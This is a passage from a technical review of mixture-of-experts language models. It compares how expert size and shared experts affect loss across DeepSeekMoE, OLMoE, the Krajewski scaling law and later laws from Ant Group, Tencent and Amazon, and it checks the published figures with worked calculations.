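| 142.3 billion, half as many experts active | 245 billion | DeepSeek 67B, dense | 18.2% | 1.888 / 1.905 |

(Losses are not comparable between the smallest models and the largest. The small models had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and the large ones 100,000, so each token of the large models covers more text and is harder to predict.)

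The most informative comparisons are with GShard, because they hold total and active parameters nearly constant. At 2 billion parameters, splitting and sharing together lowered the loss by 0.059. The score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, rose from 50.5 to 54.8, and the score on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, rose from 10.2 to 16.6. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to reach the same loss, which raised its computation per token by 35%.

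The baseline with 16 full-sized experts always active is in effect a dense model with a feed-forward layer 16 times the usual size. It has as many expert weights as the DeepSeekMoE model but uses all of them for every token. Dai and colleagues treat its performance as the upper bound for an MoE model with that many weights, and DeepSeekMoE came within 0.002 of its loss with about a sixth of the computation. They claim this result only at this scale, about 2 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

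The 16-billion-parameter experiment had no GShard baseline, so it cannot show what splitting contributed. Each layer of the model had 64 routed experts and 2 shared ones, all a quarter of the standard size. Each token used 6 of the routed experts and both shared ones, which gave the model 2.8 billion active parameters. It roughly matched DeepSeek 7B, a dense model trained on the same data, although it did better at recalling facts and worse on multiple-choice tests. The researchers also report that it did better than Meta's LLaMA2 7B on most benchmarks with 40% of the computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the DeepSeek corpus contained much more Chinese text and was richer in mathematics and code.

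They chose not to split the experts of this model any further, because very small experts can make the hardware less efficient. They also lowered the load-balancing penalty to 0.001, from 0.01 in the small models. In their set-up, a stronger penalty made the model worse without increasing speed.

The largest DeepSeekMoE model had 128 routed experts and 4 shared ones, each an eighth of the standard size, and each token used 12 of the routed experts and all of the shared ones. Its loss was 0.085 lower than GShard's. This gap was wider than at 2 billion parameters, but the DeepSeekMoE model was also about 6% larger than the GShard model, and its experts were more finely split than at the smaller scale. The dense model with 67 billion parameters did better than GShard but worse than DeepSeekMoE.

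Dai and colleagues called these runs preliminary. The dense model was trained on only 3.6 tokens per parameter, compared with about 290 for DeepSeek 7B. It was far from fully trained, so the figures of 28.5% and 18.2% from the comparison with it might not hold after a longer run.

### Which change helped

To separate the effects of the two changes, Dai and colleagues trained more 2-billion-parameter models, all with the same number of total and active parameters. Making one full-sized expert shared improved results on most benchmarks. Splitting every expert in two, which gave 1 shared and 31 routed experts, improved overall performance again, and splitting every expert into quarters improved it further.

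DeepSeekMoE also trained a model in which each token used the shared expert and only 3 of the 63 routed ones. This model outperformed GShard with half the active expert parameters.

DeepSeekMoE also tested the finished model by blocking the experts with the highest router scores for each token, so that the layer had to use lower-ranked ones. The loss rose faster than in the enlarged GShard model, which had started from the same loss. DeepSeekMoE's routed experts therefore overlapped less than GShard's and were harder to replace. This is encouraging for interpretability, because switching off an expert removes an ability only if the other experts cannot take over. However, an expert that is hard to replace may still handle many unrelated things.

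Switching off the shared expert and activating one more routed expert instead raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414, well above the 2.060 of a small dense model with 0.2 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues concluded that routed experts cannot replace the shared one. The result shows how heavily this model relied on an expert that was present for every token in training. It provides little evidence about whether a model trained without a shared expert would be worse. Testing that requires training both kinds of model.

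### OLMoE's tests

Muennighoff and colleagues trained both kinds, along with other variants, while designing OLMoE. The final model has 64 experts in each layer and no shared expert, and each token uses 8 of the 64. It has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active, and was trained on 5.1 trillion tokens. The researchers changed one setting at a time in their experiments, but warned that some results might differ with other settings.

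They tested granularity with three models of equal total and active parameters:

| Experts | Active | Expert width | G | Combinations | Change in benchmark performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8,192 | 1 | 8 | – |
| 32 | 4 | 2,048 | 4 | 35,960 | about 10% better |
| 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 8 | 4,426,165,368 | another 1–2% better |

The gain of about 10% was on HellaSwag and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, after about 130 billion training tokens. Training and validation loss also improved with each step.

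The gain shrank quickly, partly because the move from 8 to 32 experts split each expert in four, while the move from 32 to 64 split each only in two. Even per halving, the gain fell from roughly 5% to 1–2%. The number of combinations grew by a factor of about 4,500 in the first move and about 123,000 in the second, so the benefit does not rise in step with the number of combinations.

The test stopped at 64 experts, so it doesn't show that still smaller experts would be worse. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that the recommended number for their compute budget was 256 under the scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues. They stayed at 64 because the gains were shrinking and because that law assumes a compute-optimal amount of training data, while OLMoE used far more.

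OLMoE compares an MoE model of the same size as its final model with a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 130 billion tokens. The dense model's feed-forward layers had 8,192 neurons, the same as the eight active experts combined. The MoE model reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens. Since the two models do nearly the same computation per token, the efficiency leverage is about 3 at a dense-model budget of roughly 10²¹ FLOPs.

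In wall-clock time the advantage was only about twofold, because the MoE model needed a third of the tokens but processed them at 63% of the dense model's speed. It had to keep 6.9 billion parameters in memory and processed 23,600 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 37,500 for the dense model. Muennighoff and colleagues thought better software could narrow the speed gap.

Three of their other experiments bear on how experts specialise:

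- **Who chooses.** Models in which each token picks its experts did better on the same number of tokens than models in which each expert picks its tokens, the method that Krajewski and colleagues used. The second method ran about 20% faster.
- **Balancing.** Without a balancing penalty, the first layer at first sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later took some of them, and the other six remained practically unused. With the penalty, the model reached a lower loss within a few billion tokens.
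- **Starting from a dense model.** One can save training compute by copying a trained dense layer into every expert and letting the copies drift apart. An MoE model that started from random weights caught up with such a model after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of what the original dense model had needed.

The balancing result poses a dilemma for designers of interpretable models. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the balancing penalty may keep experts from specialising, but when they left it out, most of the experts learned almost nothing.

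### Should a layer have a shared expert?

In OLMoE's test, a model with one shared expert did slightly worse than one without. The paper describes the comparison in two different ways, but its combination counts fit a model with 4 of 32 routed experts active and one with 3 of 31 plus a shared expert. Muennighoff and colleagues attributed the result to lost flexibility, since sharing an expert reduces the number of possible expert combinations from 35,960 to 4,495. This explanation is weak, because sharing helped in DeepSeek's models despite the same proportional loss.

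They did not reject the underlying idea. They thought a model should be able to learn for itself which experts to use often or always, and that the balancing penalty makes this difficult.

Two larger studies from 2025 varied the fraction of active experts that were shared. At Ant Group, Tian and colleagues kept the number of active experts constant and replaced routed experts with shared ones until 83% of the active experts were shared. Having no shared expert usually gave a higher loss than having a few, and a high fraction gave a higher loss still. The best fraction was 16.7% (two of twelve active experts) for training budgets up to about 10²⁰ FLOPs, and 8.3% (one of twelve) for larger budgets. Because serious training runs are much larger than 10²⁰ FLOPs, the researchers recommend a single shared expert. One of twelve was also the smallest fraction above zero that they reported, so an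 even smaller shared expert might do as well or better.

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent varied the proportion of active experts that are shared from 0 to 70% and fitted a parabola to the losses. The fitted loss is lowest at 31%, regardless of model size or the amount of data. For most common configurations, any proportion between 13% and 31% gives a loss within 0.001 of the best. With their preferred total of seven active experts, this range means one or two shared experts.

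| Study | Shared share tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 1, 2 or 4 of 8 active experts | Loss of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None, or 1 of 4 | Slightly worse with a shared expert |
| Tian and colleagues | 0 to 83% | Best at 16.7%, or 8.3% above 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 to 70% | Best at 31%, nearly flat from 13% |

The two sweeps disagree less than their headline figures suggest, and mainly about larger compute budgets. A typical model in the Tencent study had 181 million active parameters and, at the longest training length, saw 50 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At such budgets the Ant Group study found 16.7% best, which is within Tencent's nearly flat range. DeepSeek's three results from 2024 are consistent with this, with the lowest loss at 25% and a difference of 0.005 between the best and the worst. Zhao and colleagues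 at Tencent infer from small models that the best share does not change with scale, whereas Tian and colleagues at Ant Group saw it fall as budgets grew.

OLMoE's result remains an exception. Its model with a shared expert had a share of 25%, close to Tencent's optimum, and should have done slightly better than the model without one. On a parabola with its lowest point at 31%, the excess loss at zero is about three times the excess at 13%. If the excess at 13% is at most 0.001, leaving out the shared expert raises the loss by no more than about 0.003. A difference that small could easily change sign with the data, the balancing method or the random starting weights. However, Zhao and colleagues describe their models with shared experts as significantly better than those without, so the drop in loss from zero to one shared expert may be larger than the smooth curve implies. The evidence favors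 one shared expert in a large model, but not strongly, and Tian and colleagues class sharing as a secondary design choice.

Open models differ in their use of shared experts. Ling-mini-beta has one. Zhao and colleagues count nine active experts in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which add one shared expert to eight routed ones, and eight in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has no shared expert. The shared portion of DeepSeek's active experts has fallen from 25% in the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model to 11% in DeepSeek-V3.1, a change that the Ant Group results would support.

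Every token passes through a shared expert, so an observer cannot learn what it does from the tokens it receives. This is a drawback in an interpretable model, but a shared expert may also take over common knowledge that would otherwise clutter the routed experts. Including one changes loss only slightly in either direction, so designers can choose based on interpretability and give up very little capability.

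## The first scaling law for expert size

The DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE experiments showed that splitting experts lowers loss, but each compared only a few expert sizes, so a designer could not use them to determine how small the experts in a much larger model should be. Krajewski and colleagues made expert size a variable in a scaling law, which a designer can use to calculate the best granularity for a given compute budget.

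### The training runs

Krajewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments. They trained MoE models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. They tested granularities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and kept the expansion rate at 64, so the layers had between 64 and 1,024 experts. For comparison, they trained dense models with 3 to 85 million parameters.

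The law rests on little evidence about models that are both large and finely split. Only 13 of the 78 listed MoE runs at E = 64 used G = 16, and the largest of those models had 49 million active parameters and about 2.1 billion in total. The model with 3.7 billion total parameters was trained only at G = 1, 2 and 4.

Every run used the same peak learning rate. The same group later found that the best rate falls as the number of experts rises, at least for full-sized experts, so the rate may have been somewhat too high for the finest models. If so, the law understates the benefit of splitting experts. The researchers also added a normalization step that rescales the MoE layer's output. It helped slightly at G = 1, but they describe it as crucial for models with smaller experts.

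### Deriving the law

The derivation combines two observations. When Krajewski and colleagues held model size and training data constant and varied only G, the loss fell towards a floor. After they subtracted the floor, the remaining loss formed a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, which is the mark of a power law:

L = g/G^γ + h

For a model with 25 million active parameters and 16 billion training tokens, for example, the floor h was 3.12. When they instead held G constant and varied model size and data, the loss followed the Chinchilla equation. Its constants could in principle differ for each value of G:

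L = c_G + a_G/N^(α_G) + b_G/D^(β_G)

Both equations describe the same models, so they must agree. The researchers asked whether each constant in the second equation could depend on G.

1. The term c_G comes from the unpredictability of the text, which has nothing to do with the architecture, so c is the same for every G.
2. Raising the training data from 16 to 65 billion tokens lowered the loss by almost the same amount at every granularity. The data term b/D^β therefore does not depend on G either.
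3. If the exponent α changed with G, the loss would generally not follow a power law in G at a fixed model size, as it did in the experiments. The researchers therefore kept α constant.
4. Only a_G is left. To match the first equation, it has to take the form g/G^γ + a.

The result is

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is the total number of parameters, excluding the embeddings that convert tokens to vectors and back. In this law, splitting the experts has the same effect as making the model somewhat larger, but does not reduce the loss from limited data.

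The constant a limits how much splitting can achieve. Without it, the model-size term would vanish as G grew, and a tiny model with infinitely small experts could reach the lowest possible loss if it had enough data. Krajewski and colleagues kept a because they thought an MoE model was unlikely to do better than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. This is an assumption about very high granularity, where they had no measurements.

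### The fitted constants

| Fit | c | g | γ | a | α | b | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE, E = 64 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.58 | 18.1 | 0.115 | 30.8 | 0.147 |
| MoE, E = 64, without the best fifth of the runs | 0.472 | 2.07 | 0.570 | 17.6 | 0.114 | 26.7 | 0.140 |
| MoE, E = 16 | 0.472 | 1.18 | 0.986 | 19.64 | 0.124 | 57.07 | 0.169 |
| Dense | 0.47 | – | – | 16.3 | 0.126 | 26.7 | 0.127 |

The main fit has a root-mean-square error of 0.015 in loss. To test whether it extrapolates, the researchers removed the 20% of models with the lowest loss, fitted the law to the rest and used it to predict the losses of the models they had removed. The error rose only to 0.019. The granularity constants g and γ hardly changed, while the data constants b and β changed more, but in ways that partly cancel.

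An error of 0.015 is small relative to the total benefit of splitting experts, but not relative to the gain from the last steps. For the model with 25 million active parameters, the law predicts that loss will fall by 0.15 from G = 1 to G = 16, with only 0.019 of that coming from the step from 8 to 16. The experiments clearly show that G = 1 is worse than G = 8, but they give much weaker evidence about how the curve continues beyond 16.

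The version that Krajewski and colleagues published at ICML 2024 has the same constants and table of recommended models. It lists Jan Ludziejewski as first author, uses R instead of E for the expansion rate, and adds an appendix on dense models.

The fit at E = 16 comes from fewer and shorter runs, and its constants differ considerably. For a model with 1 billion active parameters, it predicts a maximum gain from splitting of about 0.07, roughly half the gain at E = 64. It also predicts that half of this gain is reached by G = 2, sooner than at E = 64. The researchers call this a preliminary study, but it suggests that splitting helps less when a layer has fewer parameters to choose from.

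### A model with 1 billion active parameters

To apply the law, one first needs the total number of parameters. In the architecture of Krajewski and colleagues, each block has 4 × (model width)² weights in attention and 8 × (model width)² × E in the experts. A token uses all of the attention weights and 8 × (model width)² of the expert weights. The ratio of total to active parameters is therefore

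(8E + 4)/12 = (8 × 64 + 4)/12 = 43

A model with 1 billion active parameters has 43 billion in total. For N = 43 billion, N^−0.115 is 0.0599, so the part of the loss that depends on granularity G is 2.1 × 0.0599/G^0.58, or 0.126/G^0.58.

| G | Experts per layer | Predicted drop in loss from G = 1 | Share of the largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0.042 | 33% |
| 4 | 256 | 0.069 | 55% |
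| 8 | 512 | 0.088 | 70% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 0.101 | 80% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.114 | 91% |
| Infinite | Infinite | 0.126 | 100% |

Each doubling of G achieves a third of the loss reduction still available from smaller experts, so most of the gain comes early. Going from G = 1 to G = 16 lowers the loss by about 0.10, and even infinitely small experts would lower it by only another 0.025. If the law is right, a designer who wants experts far smaller than those at G = 16 for interpretability can expect almost no further improvement in loss to help offset the extra routing.

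The paper's own figures provide a check on this arithmetic. For the same model with G = 16 and 28.94 billion training tokens, the law gives

0.47 + 1.083 + 0.025 + 0.893 = 2.471

where the second and third terms come from model size and granularity and the last from the data. Krajewski and colleagues list a loss of 2.491. The formula also comes out 0.01 to 0.02 too low for the smallest and largest models in their table, probably because the published constants are rounded. If N were the number of active parameters, the formula would give 3.07, which rules out that reading.

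### The recommended models

The router uses more compute when it has more experts to score, so finer experts are not always better for a fixed compute budget. Krajewski and colleagues included this extra compute and searched numerically for the combination of model size, training data and granularity with the lowest predicted loss. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the fit 100 times on random samples of 80% of the data. The column for the range of G gives the 10th and 90th percentiles.

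| Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Best G | Range of G | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.3 billion | 4.37 billion | 2.95 × 10¹⁸ | 8 | 8 | 3.133 |
| 1 billion | 43 billion | 28.94 billion | 1.93 × 10²⁰ | 16 | 16 | 2.491 |
| 3 billion | 129 billion | 72.9 billion | 1.41 × 10²¹ | 16 | 16–32 | 2.245 |
| 7 billion | 301 billion | 137.6 billion | 6.46 × 10²¹ | 32 | 32 | 2.076 |
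| 70 billion | 3 trillion | 941 billion | 4.16 × 10²³ | 32 | 32–64 | 1.694 |
| 300 billion | 12.9 trillion | 2.96 trillion | 5.69 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 64 | 1.503 |
| 1 trillion | 43 trillion | 7.94 trillion | 4.97 × 10²⁵ | 64 | 64 | 1.367 |

The best granularity (G) rises from 8 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 64 at 5 × 10²⁵, and the standard choice of G = 1 is almost never best. The best value rises because routing takes up a smaller share of the computation in a wider model, so a large model can use more experts without routing becoming too large a share.

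Every recommendation above G = 16 is an extrapolation, because no run used to fit the law had a higher granularity. The model sizes are extrapolated too. Even the model in the first row is slightly larger than any the researchers trained, and the one in the last row requires about 2.5 million times the compute of their most expensive runs, which used roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The narrow ranges for G can make the recommendations look more certain than they are. Resampling measures how much the recommendations depend on which runs are included, but it can't test whether the power law still holds at G = 64, because none of the samples contains a model with such small experts. The listed values of G are also all powers of two, which hides smaller changes. The recommended number of tokens varies more visibly, from 5.3 to 16.9 trillion for the largest model.

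At E = 16, the best granularity again rises with compute, from 8–16 for a model with 100 million active parameters to 32–128 for one with a trillion. A layer with a lower expansion rate has fewer experts at the same G, so it can be split more finely before routing takes much compute, even though splitting helps it less.

### The claimed savings over dense models

Krajewski and colleagues estimate that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs is as good as a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, an efficiency leverage of 20. They predict that the advantage grows with scale and exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOPs.

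One can reproduce the first figure from the constants. The MoE model with 1 billion active parameters and G = 16 takes 1.93 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train and reaches a predicted loss of 2.471. Under the dense law, the dense model that reaches that loss with the least compute has about 4 billion parameters and trains on about 176 billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 22 times as much. With the published loss of 2.491, the factor is 19. The second figure is harder to reproduce. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same calculation gives a factor of roughly 28 to 34. Rounding may explain much of the difference, because the curves are so shallow that changing an exponent by 0.0005 noticeably changes the compute needed to reach a given loss.

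Most of the compute saving comes from adding parameters, not from making the experts smaller. With the same constants, an MoE model with full-sized experts (G = 1, E = 64) would need about 1.9 times as much compute as the G = 16 model to reach a loss of 2.471. The dense model would need about 11 times as much as the model with full-sized experts. The MoE model also requires storing 43 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion for the dense model.

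The full factor of 20 may not appear in practice. The largest dense model in the study had 85 million parameters and trained on 33 billion tokens, so the dense side of the comparison extrapolates by a factor of about 250 in compute. Other groups have measured smaller advantages, such as a leverage of about 3 for OLMoE, although its expansion rate was only 8. A later law by Ludziejewski and colleagues, much of the same team, covers up to 32 full-sized experts with separately tuned learning rates. They illustrate their chart of savings with a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is a factor of only 1.7. This is far below the earlier claim but does not contradict it, because they do not specify how many experts the example refers to.

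The appendix added to the ICML version covers models trained on a fixed number of tokens, the setting in which Clark and colleagues had predicted that dense models would overtake MoE models. Krajewski and colleagues set the MoE law equal to the dense law and report that the two cross at 1.9 trillion parameters when the models train on 130 billion tokens. Solving their equation with G = 1 does give 1.9 trillion. But with the published constants, the MoE model has the lower loss only above that size, the reverse of what the appendix describes.

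The equation uses the same N on both sides, so it compares models with equal total parameters. Above the crossover, the law violates the assumption that led the researchers to keep the constant a. If the two models have equal active parameters, the fitted laws favor the MoE model at every realistic size, and there is no crossover. The law therefore does not reproduce the earlier prediction it was meant to explain. The broader argument against that prediction is that training data should grow with model size, and this argument does not depend on the calculation.

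### The failure at G = 64

The law predicts that finer experts always lower the loss for a given model size and dataset. However, Krajewski and colleagues found that models with a width of 256, an expansion rate of 64 and G = 64 performed worse than less finely split ones, though they do not report by how much.

The router's size may explain this decline. Such a layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 experts, each with only 16 hidden neurons. The router needs 256 weights per expert, or about 1.05 million in total, while the experts that process a token contain only 0.52 million. The researchers observed the decline particularly when the router had more parameters than the active experts. At E = 64, that happens whenever G exceeds an eighth of the model width, which is 32 here. Their recommended trillion-parameter model would be about 17,500 wide, so G = 64 would be far below the limit.

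They treated the failure as a corner case and suggested that a better routing method or more carefully chosen starting weights might prevent it, but tested neither. The formula has no term that could make the loss rise again at high granularity, so it cannot predict where such failures begin. The later laws of Tian and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues allow for a rise, and both place the best granularity at an intermediate value.

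### A test at 56 billion parameters

Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa (2025), in *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters*, tested whether splitting experts still helps in models much larger than those used to fit the law. They trained the models at NVIDIA and presented the results at an ICML 2025 workshop. Their largest models had 56 billion total parameters, 15 times as many as the largest in the 2024 study.

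They started from two common designs with 8 full-sized experts. The first sends each token to one expert, like Google's Switch model, and the second sends it to two, like Mistral's Mixtral. They then split each expert into eight and activated eight times as many, which raises G from 1 to 8.

| Total / active parameters | Tokens | Active experts, G = 1 and G = 8 | Loss, G = 1 and G = 8 | Average benchmark score, G = 1 and G = 8 |
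|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 billion / 2.7 billion | 50 billion | 1 of 8, 8 of 64 | 2.233, 2.183 | 48.4, 50.6 |
| 11.1 billion / 3.9 billion | 50 billion | 2 of 8, 16 of 64 | 2.168, 2.166 | 50.5, 51.5 |
| 55.8 billion / 10.7 billion | 300 billion | 1 of 8, 8 of 64 | 1.811, 1.779 | 57.3, 59.0 |
| 55.8 billion / 17.1 billion | 300 billion | 2 of 8, 16 of 64 | 1.780, 1.757 | 58.8, 60.5 |

(The averages cover seven tests for the smaller models and eleven for the larger ones. Before testing, the researchers trained every model a little further on filtered question-and-answer data, using 10% of the original number of tokens.)

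At the larger size, splitting the experts lowered the loss by 0.032 in the first design and 0.023 in the second, and raised the average score by 1.7 points in both. Finer experts did better in 20 of the 22 comparisons. The finely split model with 10.7 billion active parameters also matched the quality of the model with full-sized experts and 17.1 billion active parameters, while using 37% fewer.

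The improvement in loss is smaller than the 2024 law suggests. For a model of this total size, the constants for E = 64 predict a drop of about 0.09 from G = 1 to G = 8, and those for E = 16 predict about 0.05. The NVIDIA models had an expansion rate of only 8, so an even smaller gain would fit this pattern. They also used gated experts, a different routing method and different training text, so the comparison is only approximate.

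The effect of training length is a more serious problem for the law. Krajewski and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter models on 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens and measured how many fewer training steps each needed to reach the final loss of the model with one full-sized expert active:

| Model | 25 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 64 experts active | 21.6% | 27.9% | 33.6% |
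| 2 of 8 experts active | 34.5% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| 16 of 64 experts active | 24.6% | 32.8% | 39.4% |

In the design with more active parameters, splitting experts hurt after 25 billion tokens, made no difference after 50 billion and helped after 100 billion. The 2024 law has no interaction between granularity and data, so it predicts the same benefit in loss at every training length. A constant benefit could still save more steps as training continues, because the loss curve flattens, but it could not explain why splitting went from harmful to helpful.

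The researchers suspected that the router needs time to learn how to use many experts. They examined its scores during training and found that it gave most of the weight to a single expert at first, then gradually spread it over the others. Activating 16 small experts helps little while one of them gets most of the weight.

The order of two steps in the router also proved important. The layer can apply the softmax to all the experts' scores and then keep the top k, or it can keep the top k scores and apply the softmax only to those. Only the second order guarantees that the chosen experts' weights add up to one. If the softmax comes first and the eight chosen experts out of 64 hold half the total weight, the layer's output shrinks by half.

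| 11-billion-parameter model | Loss, softmax first | Loss, top k first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 64 experts active | 2.219 | 2.183 |
| 2 of 8 experts active | 2.175 | 2.168 |
| 16 of 64 experts active | 2.194 | 2.166 |

The order made little difference with full-sized experts but a large one with small experts. With the softmax first, the gain from splitting in the design with fewer active parameters would have been 0.014 instead of 0.050. In the other design, the finely split model would have been clearly worse than the one with full-sized experts. (The model with one active expert has to apply the softmax first. A softmax over a single score always gives 1, and the router would then get no signal to learn from.)

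Krajewski and colleagues think that weights with a constant sum may keep the size of the layer's output stable, which would fit the 2024 finding that an extra normalization step was crucial for small experts. They also expect that a different router design or longer training might reduce the difference. DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE both apply the softmax first, so their experiments may understate what splitting can achieve. A model with very small experts can do badly because of how its router combines them, and anyone who ignores this when comparing models could blame the experts' size for a fault that can be fixed.

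The researchers tested granularities only up to 8, although the law recommends 32 for a model with 7 billion active parameters. They expected higher values to increase the gains but to be harder to implement efficiently. They also assumed that all the models use the hardware equally well. Their longest runs used 28 training tokens per active parameter, far fewer than many current models use. In their experiments, the benefit of small experts was still growing with the amount of data.

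## Whether there is a best expert size

Under the 2024 law of Krajewski and colleagues, only the router's compute limits how finely a designer should split a layer. Three later groups fitted their own laws. Researchers at Ant Group and at Tencent found a best expert size, below which the loss rises. Researchers at Amazon fitted a law in which finer splitting always lowers the loss, although the losses they measured stopped falling at their finest setting.

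The fine-grained end of this curve matters most for interpretability. If the curve only flattens, designers can make experts as small as they like with routing overhead as the only drawback, but if it turns upward, very small experts also make the model worse at predicting text.

### Ling's U-shaped curve

Tian and colleagues, of the Ling team at Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and used some of them to isolate the effect of expert size. They began with layers of 64 routed experts, each as wide as the model, and sent every token to two of these and one shared expert. They then split each expert into 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 parts and activated proportionally more, which kept the experts' total and active parameters the same. In the finest layers, each token used 16 of 512 routed experts and 8 shared ones.

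These tests covered G from 4 to 32 at six model sizes, with widths from 384 to 1,280 and training budgets of up to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. In the smallest model at the finest setting, each expert had only 48 hidden neurons.

At every budget, the loss fell as G rose and then increased again. The lowest point stayed at a G of 16 to 24 (8 to 12 by Ling's definition) as budgets grew.

The router's compute can't explain the rise, because the team's compute formula leaves the router out. The rise also differs from the failure that Krajewski and colleagues saw at G = 64. Their router had more parameters than the active experts, while the router in Ling's finest layers has only 4% to 15% as many.

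### Ling's joint law

From these and other experiments, Tian and colleagues built a law that predicts efficiency leverage (EL) from the activation ratio A, the granularity and the training compute C:

EL = Â^(α + γ(log G_L)² + β log G_L), with α = a + d log C

G_L is granularity as Ling defines it, and equals half of G. Â is an adjusted activation ratio that stops the leverage from growing without limit as a layer gets sparser. With the published constants, Â is almost exactly A + 0.0163. The other constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117.

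The logarithm of G_L must be to base 2 and that of C to base 10, because only these, of the usual bases, reproduce both the published optimum and the team's prediction of a leverage above 7. The calculation below is for a layer with an activation ratio of 3.1%, G_L = 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOPs.

1. Â = 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473.
2. α = 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444.
3. The base-2 logarithm of 12 is 3.585, so the granularity terms are 0.0167 × 12.85 − 0.117 × 3.585 = −0.205.
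4. EL = 0.0473^(−0.649) = 7.2.

The table below shows the same calculation for other expert sizes. The last column compares each size with the best one, which is at G = 23.

| G | G_L | Leverage | Extra compute needed | Within tested range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.9 | 87% | No |
| 4 | 2 | 5.3 | 38% | Yes |
| 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 12% | Yes |
| 16 | 8 | 7.2 | 1% | Yes |
| 24 | 12 | 7.2 | under 1% | Yes |
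| 32 | 16 | 7.2 | 1% | Yes |
| 64 | 32 | 6.5 | 12% | No |
| 128 | 64 | 5.3 | 37% | No |

The curve is nearly flat from G = 16 to G = 32, so a designer loses almost nothing by missing the exact optimum. The loss is larger with coarse experts. A layer with G = 4 would need about three times as many experts of the same size to match the best layer's leverage, while splitting its existing experts would achieve this without adding parameters.

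The percentages in the table are the same at every compute budget, because C and G_L appear in separate terms of the exponent. Compute changes only the overall level. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the leverage at G = 24 is 4.6 instead of 7.2. The percentages do depend on the activation ratio, because the whole exponent applies to Â, so a sparser layer is more sensitive to expert size. This dependence follows from the formula, not from an experiment. Tian and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and tested granularity at a single activation ratio, and they acknowledge that this approach could hide interactions.

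The law was fitted to data points with a leverage below 6 and checked against those with higher leverage. It matched them well, but this check mostly concerns sparsity and scale and doesn't show how the curve behaves at granularities above 32.

The formula is a parabola in log G_L, so it is symmetric around the optimum and gives the same leverage, 5.3, at G = 128 as at G = 4. The data constrain the coarse side well, but the team trained no models at G = 64 or G = 128. The predicted decline there depends on the assumption that overly small experts reduce leverage at the same rate as overly large ones.

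### Tencent's count of active experts

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent ran 446 experiments. They fitted their law to 268, validated it on 88, and used the other 90, which were small, to test the effect of the number of active experts. In those 90 runs, they increased the numbers of routed and shared experts together and narrowed each expert in proportion, so they too split experts while keeping total and active parameters constant.

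The loss fell at first and then rose. They described this with two terms, one that grows with the number of active experts, n, and one that shrinks:

0.1577 × n + 7.2446/n

The sum is lowest where n is the square root of 7.2446/0.1577, or 6.78. The law multiplies this sum by a factor that depends only on total parameters N and active parameters N_a:

1/N^0.238 + 0.0013/N_a^0.238 + 0.045 × N_a/N

The best number of active experts is therefore the same for every model, but missing it raises the loss less in large, sparse models. For one of the team's typical models, with 2.4 billion total and 476 million active parameters, the factor is 0.0148. The law then gives a loss above the optimum by 0.078 with one active expert, 0.0045 with 4, 0.0024 with 10 and 0.020 with 20. For a model the size of Kimi K2, the factor is about a fifth as large, and any number of active experts from 4 to 12 gives a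 loss within 0.001 of the best.

Adding the number of active experts to the law reduced its average validation error from 0.0125 to 0.0083, and adding the share of shared experts reduced it to 0.0059. The rise at 20 active experts is much larger than the final law's error, but the differences between 4 and 10 are smaller than that error. The experiments therefore support an optimum between 4 and 10 active experts, but they don't determine it to two decimal places.

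The team's typical models allow an approximate conversion from the number of active experts to G. These models are 512 to 1,536 wide and use five active experts per token, each 384 to 1,024 wide, so their G is between 5.3 and 6. Splitting experts raises G and the number of active experts by the same factor, so 6.78 active experts correspond to a G of about 7 to 8. The largest number tested, 20, corresponds to a G of about 21 to 24.

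This makes Tencent's best experts two to three times as wide as Ling's for a model of the same width. The two results also differ in the number of experts each token uses, which is 12 to 18 at Ling's optimum, including the shared ones.

### Amazon's falling curve

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon published their law in August 2026. They fitted it to about 150 runs with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. At first they fitted the equation of Abnar and colleagues, which has no term for expert size, separately to each expert size. The fits were good, but the constants changed so much from one size to the next that no single set could describe all the runs. They therefore put the expert split factor, s, into the term that links sparsity and model size:

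0.712 / ((1 − S)^0.557 × N^0.170 × s^0.951)

S is the inactive share of parameters and N is the total number of parameters. Finer experts reduce the penalty for sparsity, and doubling s nearly halves this term. The exponent of 0.951 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.954. The data determine only this exponent and one other in the law separately, while the rest can change together with hardly any effect on the fit.

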